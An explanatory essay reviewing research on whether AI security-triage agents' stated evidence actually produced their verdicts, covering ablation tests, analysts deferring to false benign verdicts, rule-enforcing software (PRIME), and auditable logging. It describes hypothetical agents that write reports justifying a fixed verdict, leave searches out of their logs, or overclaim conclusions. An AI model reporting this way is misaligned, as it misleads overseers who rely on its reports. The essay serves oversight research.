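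Telling the agents to answer after five useless results only partly worked. When the software enforced the rule by allowing no action except answering, average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the open models, the judgments in the agents' own written reasoning matched the answers from the copies at 87–96% of the points compared, which suggests that the agents did not make these judgments only because someone asked. The difference between stopping a search and reaching a verdict matters more. An agent that keeps searching wastes time, but one that returns "benign" after five useless searches may miss an attack.

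*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap in decisions about whether to answer. As the penalty for wrong answers increased, the models' confidence remained as informative as before, but the models did not use it to decide when to abstain. A test of confidence therefore has to record the verdict as well as the stated confidence.

### A test of confidence under ablation

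If an agent's confidence follows its evidence, removing the decisive records should move its stated probability of an attack back towards the base rate. Suppose that one in five alerts like the one about d.hale turns out to be an attack. Suppose also that an approved trip is ten times as common in harmless cases as in attacks, and that the sign-in history and the mailbox result are each twice as common. If the three are independent, the odds of an attack with all of them are

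(1 ÷ 4) ÷ (10 × 2 × 2) = 1 ÷ 160

or a chance of 0.6%. The table gives the chance with fewer records, along with the probabilities that three invented agents might state:

| Results shown with the alert | Justified chance of an attack | Follows the evidence | Counts the results | Never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.6% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| All but the mailbox search | 1.2% | 1% | 7% | 3% |
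| All but the travel record | 5.9% | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| Mailbox search only | 11% | 12% | 13% | 3% |
| None | 20% | 19% | 20% | 3% |

Comparing only the top and bottom rows would not distinguish an agent that weighs the results from one that counts them. The two agents differ when the mailbox search is missing, because removing it leaves as many results as removing the travel record does, but much better evidence. Li and colleagues' untrained model made the mistake of counting its paragraphs rather than weighing them.

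One case is not enough to test the agent in general, since nobody knows the justified chance for a real alert so precisely. With many past cases, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes, including attacks, and work out the base rate for each kind of alert. The overall rate would be misleading. In ALERT-BENCH it was 18%, but every alert from the two telltale rules was an attack, so an agent without search results could reasonably stay near 100% on those.
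2. Just before the verdict, make several copies of the run, ask each for the probability of an attack, and discard them. Let the original run continue to a verdict.
3. Replace the decisive record with neutral text and repeat. As in the earlier ablation procedure, make a similar replacement somewhere that should not matter.
4. If the agent now relies on another record, remove that too, and continue until nothing relevant is left.
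5. Average the stated probabilities separately for attacks and harmless cases, at each stage.

If the base rate of attacks is 20%, a good agent with all its records might put the probability of an attack at 84% on average in attack cases and 4% in harmless ones. As we remove the decisive records, the two averages should move towards each other and meet near 20%. We need both kinds of case because an agent might become suspicious whenever records are missing. In harmless cases, its rising probability would look like a correct return to the base rate, but in attack cases its probability would rise or stay high when it should fall.

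Removing evidence repeatedly in step 4 can expose a weakness that a single removal leaves in doubt. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models check claims against documents and cite the sentences they relied on. In each of four rounds, the researchers deleted the sentences the model had just cited and asked again. On one set of claims, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion, perhaps because other sentences still supported the claim. After the fourth, it still kept 22%, when it should have said that it lacked enough information.

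Two further models in that study were right on about 96% of the same claims before any deletion, so their initial accuracy alone could not have distinguished them. After four rounds of deletion, the model with ordinary training kept 89% of its accuracy, while the one Deng and colleagues had trained on examples with the evidence removed kept almost none.

An agent that doesn't know the company's base rate can't be expected to return to exactly 20%. The experimenter can put the rate in the agent's instructions, or judge only whether the two averages move in the right direction and whether decisive records move them more than irrelevant ones. If the averages move correctly but are too high or too low, the agent has a calibration problem, which rescaling can often correct, but rescaling can't help an agent whose stated confidence never changes.

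The verdicts from step 2 show whether the agent acts on its own estimate. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should escalate the Lisbon alert in the bottom two rows of the table, where the chance of an attack is above 9%. An agent that states 12% or 19% there and still closes the alert has adjusted its estimate for the missing evidence but not its verdict.

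## Security analysts reviewing swapped verdicts and justifications

A company may have a person read an agent's report and agree or disagree with it, instead of re-running the agent. If the agent settled on "benign" too early, an attentive reviewer might still notice the attack. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how often reviewers catch such mistakes by showing security analysts wrong verdicts with justifications taken from other cases.

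### 25 emails, two of them with a false verdict

Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the Phishing Triage Agent used in the trial. The trial drew on 93 emails that Microsoft staff had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes by hand.

For ten malicious emails, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 received the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono similarly gave five harmless emails false malicious verdicts. None of the borrowed justifications obviously contradicted the email it was attached to. The evidence in these reports cannot have produced the verdict, because Bono chose the verdict first.

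The participants were 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, after Bono excluded 13 who scored below 40%. Each classified 25 emails as malicious or not malicious, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Shown |
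| Blind | 59 | Same as Aware | Hidden |

Each set of 25 emails contained one malicious email with a false benign verdict and one harmless email with a false malicious verdict. The agent's verdicts on the other 4 malicious and 19 harmless emails were correct. Bono told the Aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its benign verdicts about 95% correct, which matched the emails they saw (4 of 5 and 19 of 20).

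All the analysts could open screenshots, the email's text, its links and its attachments. The Aware group saw the verdict on the main page and could open the justification as a separate text file. Pay depended on speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

### Wrong benign verdicts nearly tripled the misses

The table gives the share of emails that analysts classified wrongly. The control group saw the same kinds of email without the agent's verdict.

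| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (correct) | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Malicious | Benign (false) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (false) | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

Each analyst saw only one email with a false benign verdict, so 46% corresponds to 26 of 56 analysts and 17% to 9 of 52. We can't tell whether about half the analysts would always defer to the agent or all of them would defer about half the time.

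The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Liu and Gao, whose code-auditing models similarly deferred to false assurances, describe two kinds of error from research on people: following wrong advice (commission) and missing a problem that the system did not flag (omission). A false benign verdict can lead to both at once, since it is wrong advice and leaves an attack unflagged.

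The trial is weaker evidence that analysts resist false *malicious* verdicts. A rough 95% interval for the effect of those verdicts is −13 to +24 percentage points, so a substantial effect is possible. For false benign verdicts, the interval is 12 to 46 points. The two effects differ by about 24 points, but if we treat the results as independent, the interval for that difference just includes zero.

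### The gains in speed and accuracy

Bono's main results are for the product's usual setup, in which analysts review only the emails that the agent calls malicious. Compared with the control group, these analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no mistakes and about 12% of emails were malicious. They would find 3.1 times as many if 20% of emails were malicious and the agent's precision and recall were both 80%. In both scenarios, 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails that the agent called benign, and 17% from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and explanations.

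No group actually worked this way. Bono combined the Aware group's answers on emails the agent called malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the others:

| Measure | Control group | With an agent that makes no mistakes | With an agent at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Precision in the middle column is perfect by assumption, because someone who sees only malicious emails can't raise a false alarm. In the last column, the agent catches 80% of the malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, so recall is 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70. This was not statistically significantly different from the control group's recall.

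The Aware group also spent 53% longer on each malicious email, although its total time did not differ significantly from the control group's. (The paper labels all its times as seconds, but they add up only if the analysts spent about 2.8 minutes on a malicious email, 1.8 on a harmless one and 50 on the whole set.)

### Whether anyone should read the benign verdicts

Bono concludes that people should not spend time reviewing benign verdicts, since they are likely to agree with the agent. The paper's abstract reports that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, but omits the result for benign ones.

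The same numbers suggest that a person's approval of a benign report is a weak check on it. One in 20 of the emails with a benign verdict was malicious. After an Aware analyst agrees with the verdict, the odds that the email is malicious are

(1 ÷ 19) × (0.46 ÷ 0.86) = 0.028

or a chance of 2.7%. If an analyst with the control group's error rates also judged the email harmless, the chance would fall to 1.4%. Approval after seeing the agent's output therefore removes about half of the remaining risk, while an independent judgement removes nearly three quarters. The independent judgement costs more, because the control group wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails and the Aware group only 14%.

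The agent's output seems to have mainly made analysts more willing to answer "benign". The control group flagged 83% of the malicious emails and 35% of the harmless ones, a gap of 48 points. For emails with a benign verdict, the Aware group flagged 54% of the malicious ones and 14% of the harmless ones, a gap of 40 points. The Aware group could still tell the two kinds apart almost as well, but required more evidence before calling an email malicious.

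Some of that deference was reasonable. An analyst who accepted all 20 benign verdicts without opening anything would have earned 19 points. At the Aware group's error rates, reviewing them earned 0.86 × 19 + 0.54 × 4 = 18.5 points and took longer. If recognising a malicious email had been worth ten points instead of four, reviewing would have earned 21.7. Bono's recommendation therefore depends on how harmful a missed attack is.

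Analysts found attacks when they reviewed the benign verdicts. At 80% recall, this review would raise the share of malicious emails found from 0.70 to 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.54 = 0.81. But the 20 emails took about 37 minutes to review, so finding each additional malicious email took roughly 70 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for each one at the front. A company might reasonably decide that reviewing every email this way takes too long, and could instead have analysts judge a random sample without seeing the agent's output.

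The balance may be different for other alerts. Microsoft has since extended the agent, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts, including one for accounts that an intruder has taken over by guessing passwords. Microsoft's documentation mentions controlled evaluations of the agent, but Bono's trial covered only emails.

Analysts at work also seem to question benign verdicts less. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) followed six analysts at a university SOC who used an investigating agent on 108 real tickets. According to the published counts, the analysts kept all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts but lowered 8 of its 30 malicious ones, 7 of them to benign. They also deleted the agent's stated uncertainty from 26 reports before filing them. The analysts chose which alerts to give the agent, and nobody independently established the right answers, so all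 38 benign verdicts may have been correct.

### The missing results from the Blind group

The order of the emails could also explain the 46%. For the Aware group, the wrong benign verdict always came between positions 6 and 25, among 19 harmless emails. By then an analyst might have been tired, or have come to expect harmless emails. The control group saw its emails in random order.

The Blind group could separate the two explanations because it had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts:

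Aware − Control = (Aware − Blind) + (Blind − Control)

The left side is the 29-point difference in misses. On the right, the first bracket is the effect of showing the agent's output and the second is the effect of the order. The agent's output accounts for the whole difference if the Blind group missed 17% of these emails, and the order accounts for all of it if that group missed 46%.

Bono's paper lists a comparison with the Blind group among its main measurements but does not report the group's error rates. It uses the group only to break down the gain in speed. Because Microsoft sells the agent, the choice of which results to publish is a concern, more so than bias in the published results, which include the unflattering 46% figure.

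The trial also can't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the justification. Bono does not report how many analysts opened the text file containing the justification, so the word "benign" on the main page may have been enough to sway them. The justification was only a paragraph of prose, without the queries and results of a full evidence trail.

### How well analysts explain their own verdicts

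People's reports may have similar weaknesses. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from its past alerts. With 30 minutes, their usual tools and no AI, the analysts decided whether each alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

They classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%), but gave both a correct verdict and a correct explanation in only 22 (31%). The paper also reports that, excluding missing explanations and cases with a wrong or missing verdict, 39% of explanations were correct. Four of the six distinct cases were false alarms, so always answering "false alarm" would have scored 67%, and the 83% is less impressive than it sounds.

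The gap between correct verdicts and correct reasons was widest for an alert about developers' network traffic, which a firewall rule explicitly allowed. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one gave the accepted reason, writing "developer test". By contrast, all 12 recognised a scheduled security scan, and eight explained it correctly. Analysts often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the company's database of devices.

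Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the correct verdicts, but they acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason and expressed it badly. They also applied a strict standard, counting an explanation as correct only if it identified what had triggered the alert.

The 31% figure measures whether the explanations were correct, so it is a baseline only for the accuracy of an agent's explanations. A fair comparison would give the agent the same six cases and have the same people grade its answers. The figure doesn't show whether the stated evidence caused the verdicts. Testing that would require returning an analyst to the moment before a decision and removing a log entry, which nobody can do.

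### Styles of explanation

A different presentation might make reviewers more careful. In a study by a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classified simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation. Each person saw four alerts with each style of explanation:

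| Style | Correct | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their answer after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 23% |

A counterfactual explanation described what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats. The difference in accuracy between this style and the combined style was not statistically significant. Novices sometimes accepted written rationales without questioning them.

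The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any of the styles helped. Rajhans also does not separate correct recommendations from wrong ones. If most of the AI's recommendations were correct, an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow them would also raise accuracy.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include both. They asked high school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Their published scores imply these acceptance rates:

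| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. Only presenting arguments both for and against made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. But with 25 people in each condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

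The presence of an explanation may matter more than its content. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models as stand-ins for human readers of energy forecasts. Explanations raised the models' confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A control experiment indicated that the increase in confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content.

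Rajhans produced the recommendations from a fixed template, but an investigating agent might write its own counterfactual explanation, such as "I would have escalated this login if there had been no approved trip". The agent is then claiming that its verdict depended on the approved trip, and testing that claim still requires an ablation.

### An audit with genuine, swapped and unused trails

None of these studies tested whether reviewers can tell an evidence trail that produced its verdict from one that did not. An experiment to test this needs three kinds of report:

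| Kind of report | How to make it | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | The agent investigates normally, and removing the cited records changes its verdict in at least 40 more runs out of 100 | |
| Swapped | The trail comes from another case with the same verdict, with names and dates changed | The log |
| Unused | The agent gives a verdict from the alert alone, then runs its searches and writes a report defending that verdict | Replay |

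In the Lisbon case, a swapped report might describe a colleague's approved trip as d.hale's. Analysts could catch this by checking the log, because the real travel search found no trip. An unused report, like agent B's, would match the log line by line, so analysts could catch it only with a re-run.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes. Each kind of report should include correct and incorrect verdicts, both benign and malicious. In Bono's trial every swapped justification came with a wrong verdict, so an analyst could reject the report by judging the email alone.
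2. Change names and dates in the genuine and unused reports too, and make the same changes in the case files and logs. Otherwise reviewers might recognise a swapped report by signs of editing.
3. Randomly assign reviewers to receive the report alone, the report and the log, or the report, the log and replay. Everyone can examine the case itself. A reviewer with replay chooses which records to remove and sees how many of 100 runs end in each verdict, with and without them.
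4. Give a fourth group the cases without any report. Randomise the order for every reviewer, so that late positions are not reserved for benign verdicts.
5. Ask whether the case is malicious and, for those with a report, whether the listed evidence produced the verdict. Half the reviewers in each report group should answer the first question before they see the report, since deciding first has reduced over-reliance in the research that Liu and Gao cite.
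6. Record what each reviewer opens and for how long.

The main measure is

discrimination = P(reviewer rejects the trail | swapped or unused) − P(reviewer rejects the trail | genuine)

calculated separately for swapped and unused trails. Someone who rejects everything scores zero, as does someone who accepts everything.

Reviewers without replay will probably score close to zero on unused trails. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people a language model's reasoning on simple mathematics problems. For each question, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. The researchers had found the answer by deleting each sentence and letting the model continue. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Security analysts might do better with an evidence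 trail, because this task tested single sentences rather than whole records.

Access to the log should help reviewers detect swapped trails, but only if they use it well. In the last of three small studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built an interface that linked a web agent's claims to the recorded steps and screenshots. Twelve people judged the agent's answers correctly 77% of the time with this interface and 73% of the time with the ordinary record, a difference too small to show that the interface helped. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident on average with the interface (4.8 out of 7) than without it (3.6). In an earlier study by the same researchers, people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

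The audit does not need an enormous sample. Suppose that replay raises the share of unused trails that reviewers reject from 25% to 50%. The earlier formula requires 58 judgements per group if they are all independent. One reviewer's judgements resemble each other, however. If each reviewer sees six unused trails and the correlation between their judgements is 0.2, the number roughly doubles:

58 × [1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2] = 116

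which takes about 20 reviewers per group. The trails should also come from many different cases. Bono's central result rests on only ten altered emails, and some of those may have been unusually convincing.

Replay could also mislead reviewers. If they remove only one of two redundant records, the verdict may not change, and they might wrongly reject a genuine trail. They therefore need to be able to remove several records at once. Even reviewers who use replay correctly may not miss fewer attacks, because a false travel record can actually cause a benign verdict. The answers to the first question in step 5 would show whether reviewers with replay also catch more wrong benign verdicts.

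## What a report must contain before an overseer can rely on it

Most reviewers will not have time to re-run an agent before they act on its report. A company can instead decide in advance which evidence justifies which conclusion, and use ordinary software to block the agent from reporting any conclusion that lacks that evidence.

### PRIME, which fixes the rules before the investigation

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system of this kind for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. Before the agent checks anything, the system fixes one or more *evidence routes* for each possible conclusion. Each route is a list of conditions that together justify the conclusion. A separate program runs the checks the agent requests and writes the results to a ledger. The program lets the agent report a conclusion only if the results in the ledger meet all the conditions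 of a route to that conclusion or to a stronger one.

One task uses a real advisory about a software flaw, taken from a public database. The agent can reach three conclusions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Conclusion | Evidence routes |
|---|---|
| 1. The advisory names the affected package and has a readable summary | Details present |
| 2. The advisory is ready for triage | Details present, curator review passed, severity given; *or* details present, first reference is a published advisory, link given |
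| 3. The advisory meets the full protocol | Details present, curator review passed, severity given, type of weakness given, review field filled in |

An investigation might go like this:

1. The agent confirms that the details are present, which justifies conclusion 1. Conclusion 3 is still possible, so the program holds back the weaker report and lists the remaining checks.
2. The agent checks the curator review, which fails. This rules out conclusion 3 and the first route to conclusion 2.
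3. The program points to the second route to conclusion 2. The agent checks the type of the first reference, and that fails too.
4. No stronger conclusion is possible, so the program allows only conclusion 1.

Without the program, an agent might have called the advisory ready for triage after the failed review, or stopped without trying the second route.

Both failures are artificial. Khosravi and Huo wrote the rules to demand values that no record could contain, and a curator had reviewed the real advisory. In 199 of their 480 main tasks, they set requirements that the record did not meet, so the error rates below do not measure how often agents overclaim in practice. An agent gets 33.3, 66.7 or 100 points for the strongest justified conclusion it reports, and the highest possible average is 59.2.

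| Agent | Reported an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Told to verify before concluding | 19.9% | 10.0 |
| Told to verify, and shown the routes and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Program blocks unjustified conclusions | 0% | 30.1 |
| Program also suggests the next checks | 0% | 45.5 |
| Program also runs the remaining checks if the agent stops early | 0% | 59.2 |

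Even after being shown the rules, the agent reported 67 conclusions although its own ledger contained a failed check on every route to them. The ordinary agent overclaimed less often, partly because it reached a conclusion in only 59% of the tasks that allowed one, compared with 99% for the fully informed agent. All these figures come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024.

PRIME's 0% is guaranteed, because the scoring used the same rules as the program. It confirms that the software works, but not that the rules or the checks are correct. In a separate test on 240 tasks, a language model judged some of the evidence by reading text. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions in 4.6% of these tasks, no better than the 4.2% for an informed agent without the program. Requiring a second judgement that agreed with the first reduced PRIME's rate to 0.8%.

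In another test, a language model wrote the rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trials, and mistakes in those rules caused most of the errors. Of 70 unsupported conclusions, 55 involved a certification that extends the reporting deadline, an exception the model had left out.

### What the rules constrain and what they leave open

For the Lisbon login, a route to "benign" might require an approved trip in d.hale's name, a passed phone check, and a mailbox search that covered the hour after the login and found no forwarding rule. If no route is complete, the case goes to a person.

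Suppose agent B, which answers "benign" whatever it reads, works under this rule. It tries to close the alert at once, the program blocks it, and it runs the three checks because it can't finish otherwise. All three pass, so the program lets it close the alert. The report again looks exactly like agent A's, and the evidence still has no effect on the model's answer.

The evidence now affects the reported verdict. Without the travel record, agent B would previously have answered "benign" in 96 out of 100 runs, but now it cannot close the alert in any of them. The record's comprehensiveness for the whole system therefore rises from 0 to 0.96, although the model has not changed. No experiment is needed to establish this dependence, as with the chest X-ray agent's arithmetic. AIDA's stricter standard for benign verdicts has a similar purpose, but a language model decides whether the evidence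 meets it.

The software may even supply the verdict. In the version of PRIME that scored 45.5, 35.0 of those points came from conclusions the software stated after the agent had finished without an accepted report. A simple script with no language model also reached the maximum of 59.2, because it was programmed with the field to read for every check. Khosravi and Huo accept a script as a reasonable alternative in such cases. An agent is more useful when someone first has to find the evidence.

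The rule for Lisbon also has a gap. An intruder who is in Lisbon at the same time as d.hale and tricks d.hale into approving the phone prompt would satisfy every condition if they created no forwarding rule. Requiring a device that d.hale has used before would close this gap, but someone has to think of that requirement in advance.

### Two histories that leave the same log

A rule like PRIME's depends on an honest record of the checks. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) asks what records an auditor needs to test a statement about an agent. Zhao's example is an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email".

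That sentence is too vague to test, so Zhao rewrites it to require that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fall within a *grant*. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. Three separate systems keep records: the agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

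| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three agree, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant, but the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | A delivery at the gateway, with no grant and no entry in the agent's signed log | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

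One violation is enough to contradict the firm's claim, and tx-23 is a violation. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor must also rule out emails that nobody logged.

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never establish that nothing was left out of it. Suppose an auditor must check the claim that every email the agent sent was approved, and the log lists two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

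Signing the log does not help, because a signature protects existing entries and cannot reveal one the agent never wrote. Zhao cites an experiment in which a cryptographic chain over a log kept by the agent's own software detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

The proof assumes that the independent recorder is accurate and beyond the agent's control. Under that assumption, Zhao sets three conditions for supporting a claim like the firm's:

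- *Coverage.* Evidence from outside the agent must rule out unrecorded actions, for example a gateway that every email has to pass through.
- *Authorisation.* An independent record must show that a person approved this particular action, including details such as the recipient.
- *Completeness as well as integrity.* Someone must check that nothing is missing, in addition to checking that nobody altered the entries.

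An investigating agent can leave searches out of its report as easily as emails. It might search d.hale's mailbox twice, find a forwarding rule the first time, and log only the second search, which covered a narrower time window. The mail server's access log would show the first search.

Zhao's argument also extends to causal reliance, although Zhao does not apply it there. Two agents can run the same queries, receive the same results and return the same verdict, even if only one of them relied on those results. Every record of the two runs is then identical, including those kept by independent systems, so an auditor who reads only these records cannot tell which agent relied on the evidence. More complete logging cannot solve this, because the agents differ in what they would have done with other evidence.

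### Five properties of an auditable agent

Zhao's conditions build on *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. It sets out five properties that an agent's records need before anyone can hold the agent's operators to account. The examples on the right apply these properties to the Lisbon case.

| Property | Auditor's question | What the record should include |
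|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The mailbox search's exact time window and results |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Failed queries, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Every field that the rule for closing alerts mentions |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The agent's version, and the person who allowed it to close alerts |
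| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however much else the log contains. If the log omits the time window of the mailbox search, for example, nobody can tell whether the search covered the hour after the login.

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a log whose entries are cryptographically chained, and a log with digital signatures. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. None of the five properties requires evidence that a verdict depended on a particular result. Nian and colleagues note that a record of what each step did does not show what it relied on, so someone has to infer this.

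### Links from claims to evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software meant to make that inference easier to inspect. The software copies an agent's session into a set of records. A second language model then groups the records and adds labelled links between them, so a reviewer can trace a claim in the final answer back to the files and commands behind it.

In one example, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how existing functions treat missing nodes, added a safeguard and tested it separately. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but a reviewer could see from the linked records which test covered which behaviour.

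In LEDGER, a "supports" link is a claim that one item is evidence for another, and an "informs" link is a claim that a result shaped a later step. An "informs" link is therefore a causal claim, but the second model assigns it by reading the log, without re-running anything. Kim and colleagues warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. They demonstrated the tool on two sessions and did not measure whether it helps reviewers catch mistakes.

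### Repeating a verdict is different from supporting it

A company might instead run an agent several times and trust a verdict that repeats. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 runs on invented financial cases and found that the same verdict often came from different investigations. On one set of data-quality problems, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

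In one case, which concerned a negative trade price, Sonnet's recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, but it called a tool that escalates the case to a person only in the first. The agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the software recorded "quarantine" by default whenever it could not read a decision in the model's answer. The surviving records do not show whether that happened here.

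An agent can also be perfectly consistent without investigating. IBM's Granite 3.3, included as a baseline, returned the same recorded decision in all eight runs on each of 50 compliance cases and never called a tool.

The number of runs affects these figures too. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. An agent tested with more runs per case can therefore look less consistent than an equally variable one tested with fewer.

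Khatchadourian treats support from evidence as a separate quantity, the share of an answer's checkable claims that the retained evidence justifies. Khatchadourian could not measure it because the software had overwritten some of the logs and left the tool results empty. High scores for both repeatability and support would not establish whether the evidence caused the answer, since agent B in the Lisbon case would do well on both.

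### Stated reasons as objects to explain

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, take the strictest view of what an agent writes about itself. Their design is for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, some of which may anticipate the investigation. Independent recorders capture every model call, tool call, message, memory entry and delegation, and software assembles the records into a graph of possible influences. The graph includes an agent's explanation of its own reasoning but does not causally link it to anything the agent did. Investigators must explain why the agent wrote the explanation and cannot use it as testimony.

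What they may claim depends on the evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log from one recorder, with proof that nothing is altered or missing | What the log recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus re-runs with an event removed and a confidence interval | What caused the outcome |
| E3 | The same, confirmed by independent recorders under separate control | Which person or organisation the agent acted for |

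Most reports from investigating agents would be at E0 or, with better logging, E1. The company has to arrange for the higher tiers before anything goes wrong, because an investigator can't restore a run that nobody saved. Sardianos and colleagues would also withhold E2 when a provider may have changed a model without notice and re-runs are no longer meaningful.

Sardianos and colleagues' treatment of stated reasons fits the evidence that models often fail to acknowledge information that changed their answers. The reasons are still useful for choosing experiments. If an agent says it based its verdict on an approved trip, an experimenter should remove the travel record first. Sardianos and colleagues have not built the system, and they leave open whether its recording and re-runs would be practical at normal workloads.

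### What EU and US law ask for

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system can understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. According to Zhao, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. Article 26(6) requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues call this short because some intruders go undetected for longer and some court cases last longer.

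As adopted in 2024, Annex III covers only some investigations. It includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, and systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. It also covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but under the Act's introductory text this category should not include components used solely for cybersecurity. So an agent that only sorts security alerts probably falls outside these duties, while one that helps an employer judge d.hale's conduct may fall within them.

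Articles 12, 14 and 26(6) do not require anyone to prove that the logged evidence produced a verdict. Agent B could have a complete log and keep it for six months.

In August 2025, the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, on machine-generated evidence, for public comment. Rule 702 already applies when an expert witness relies on AI. The proposed rule covered AI output that a party offers without an expert. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives an example of the gap: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

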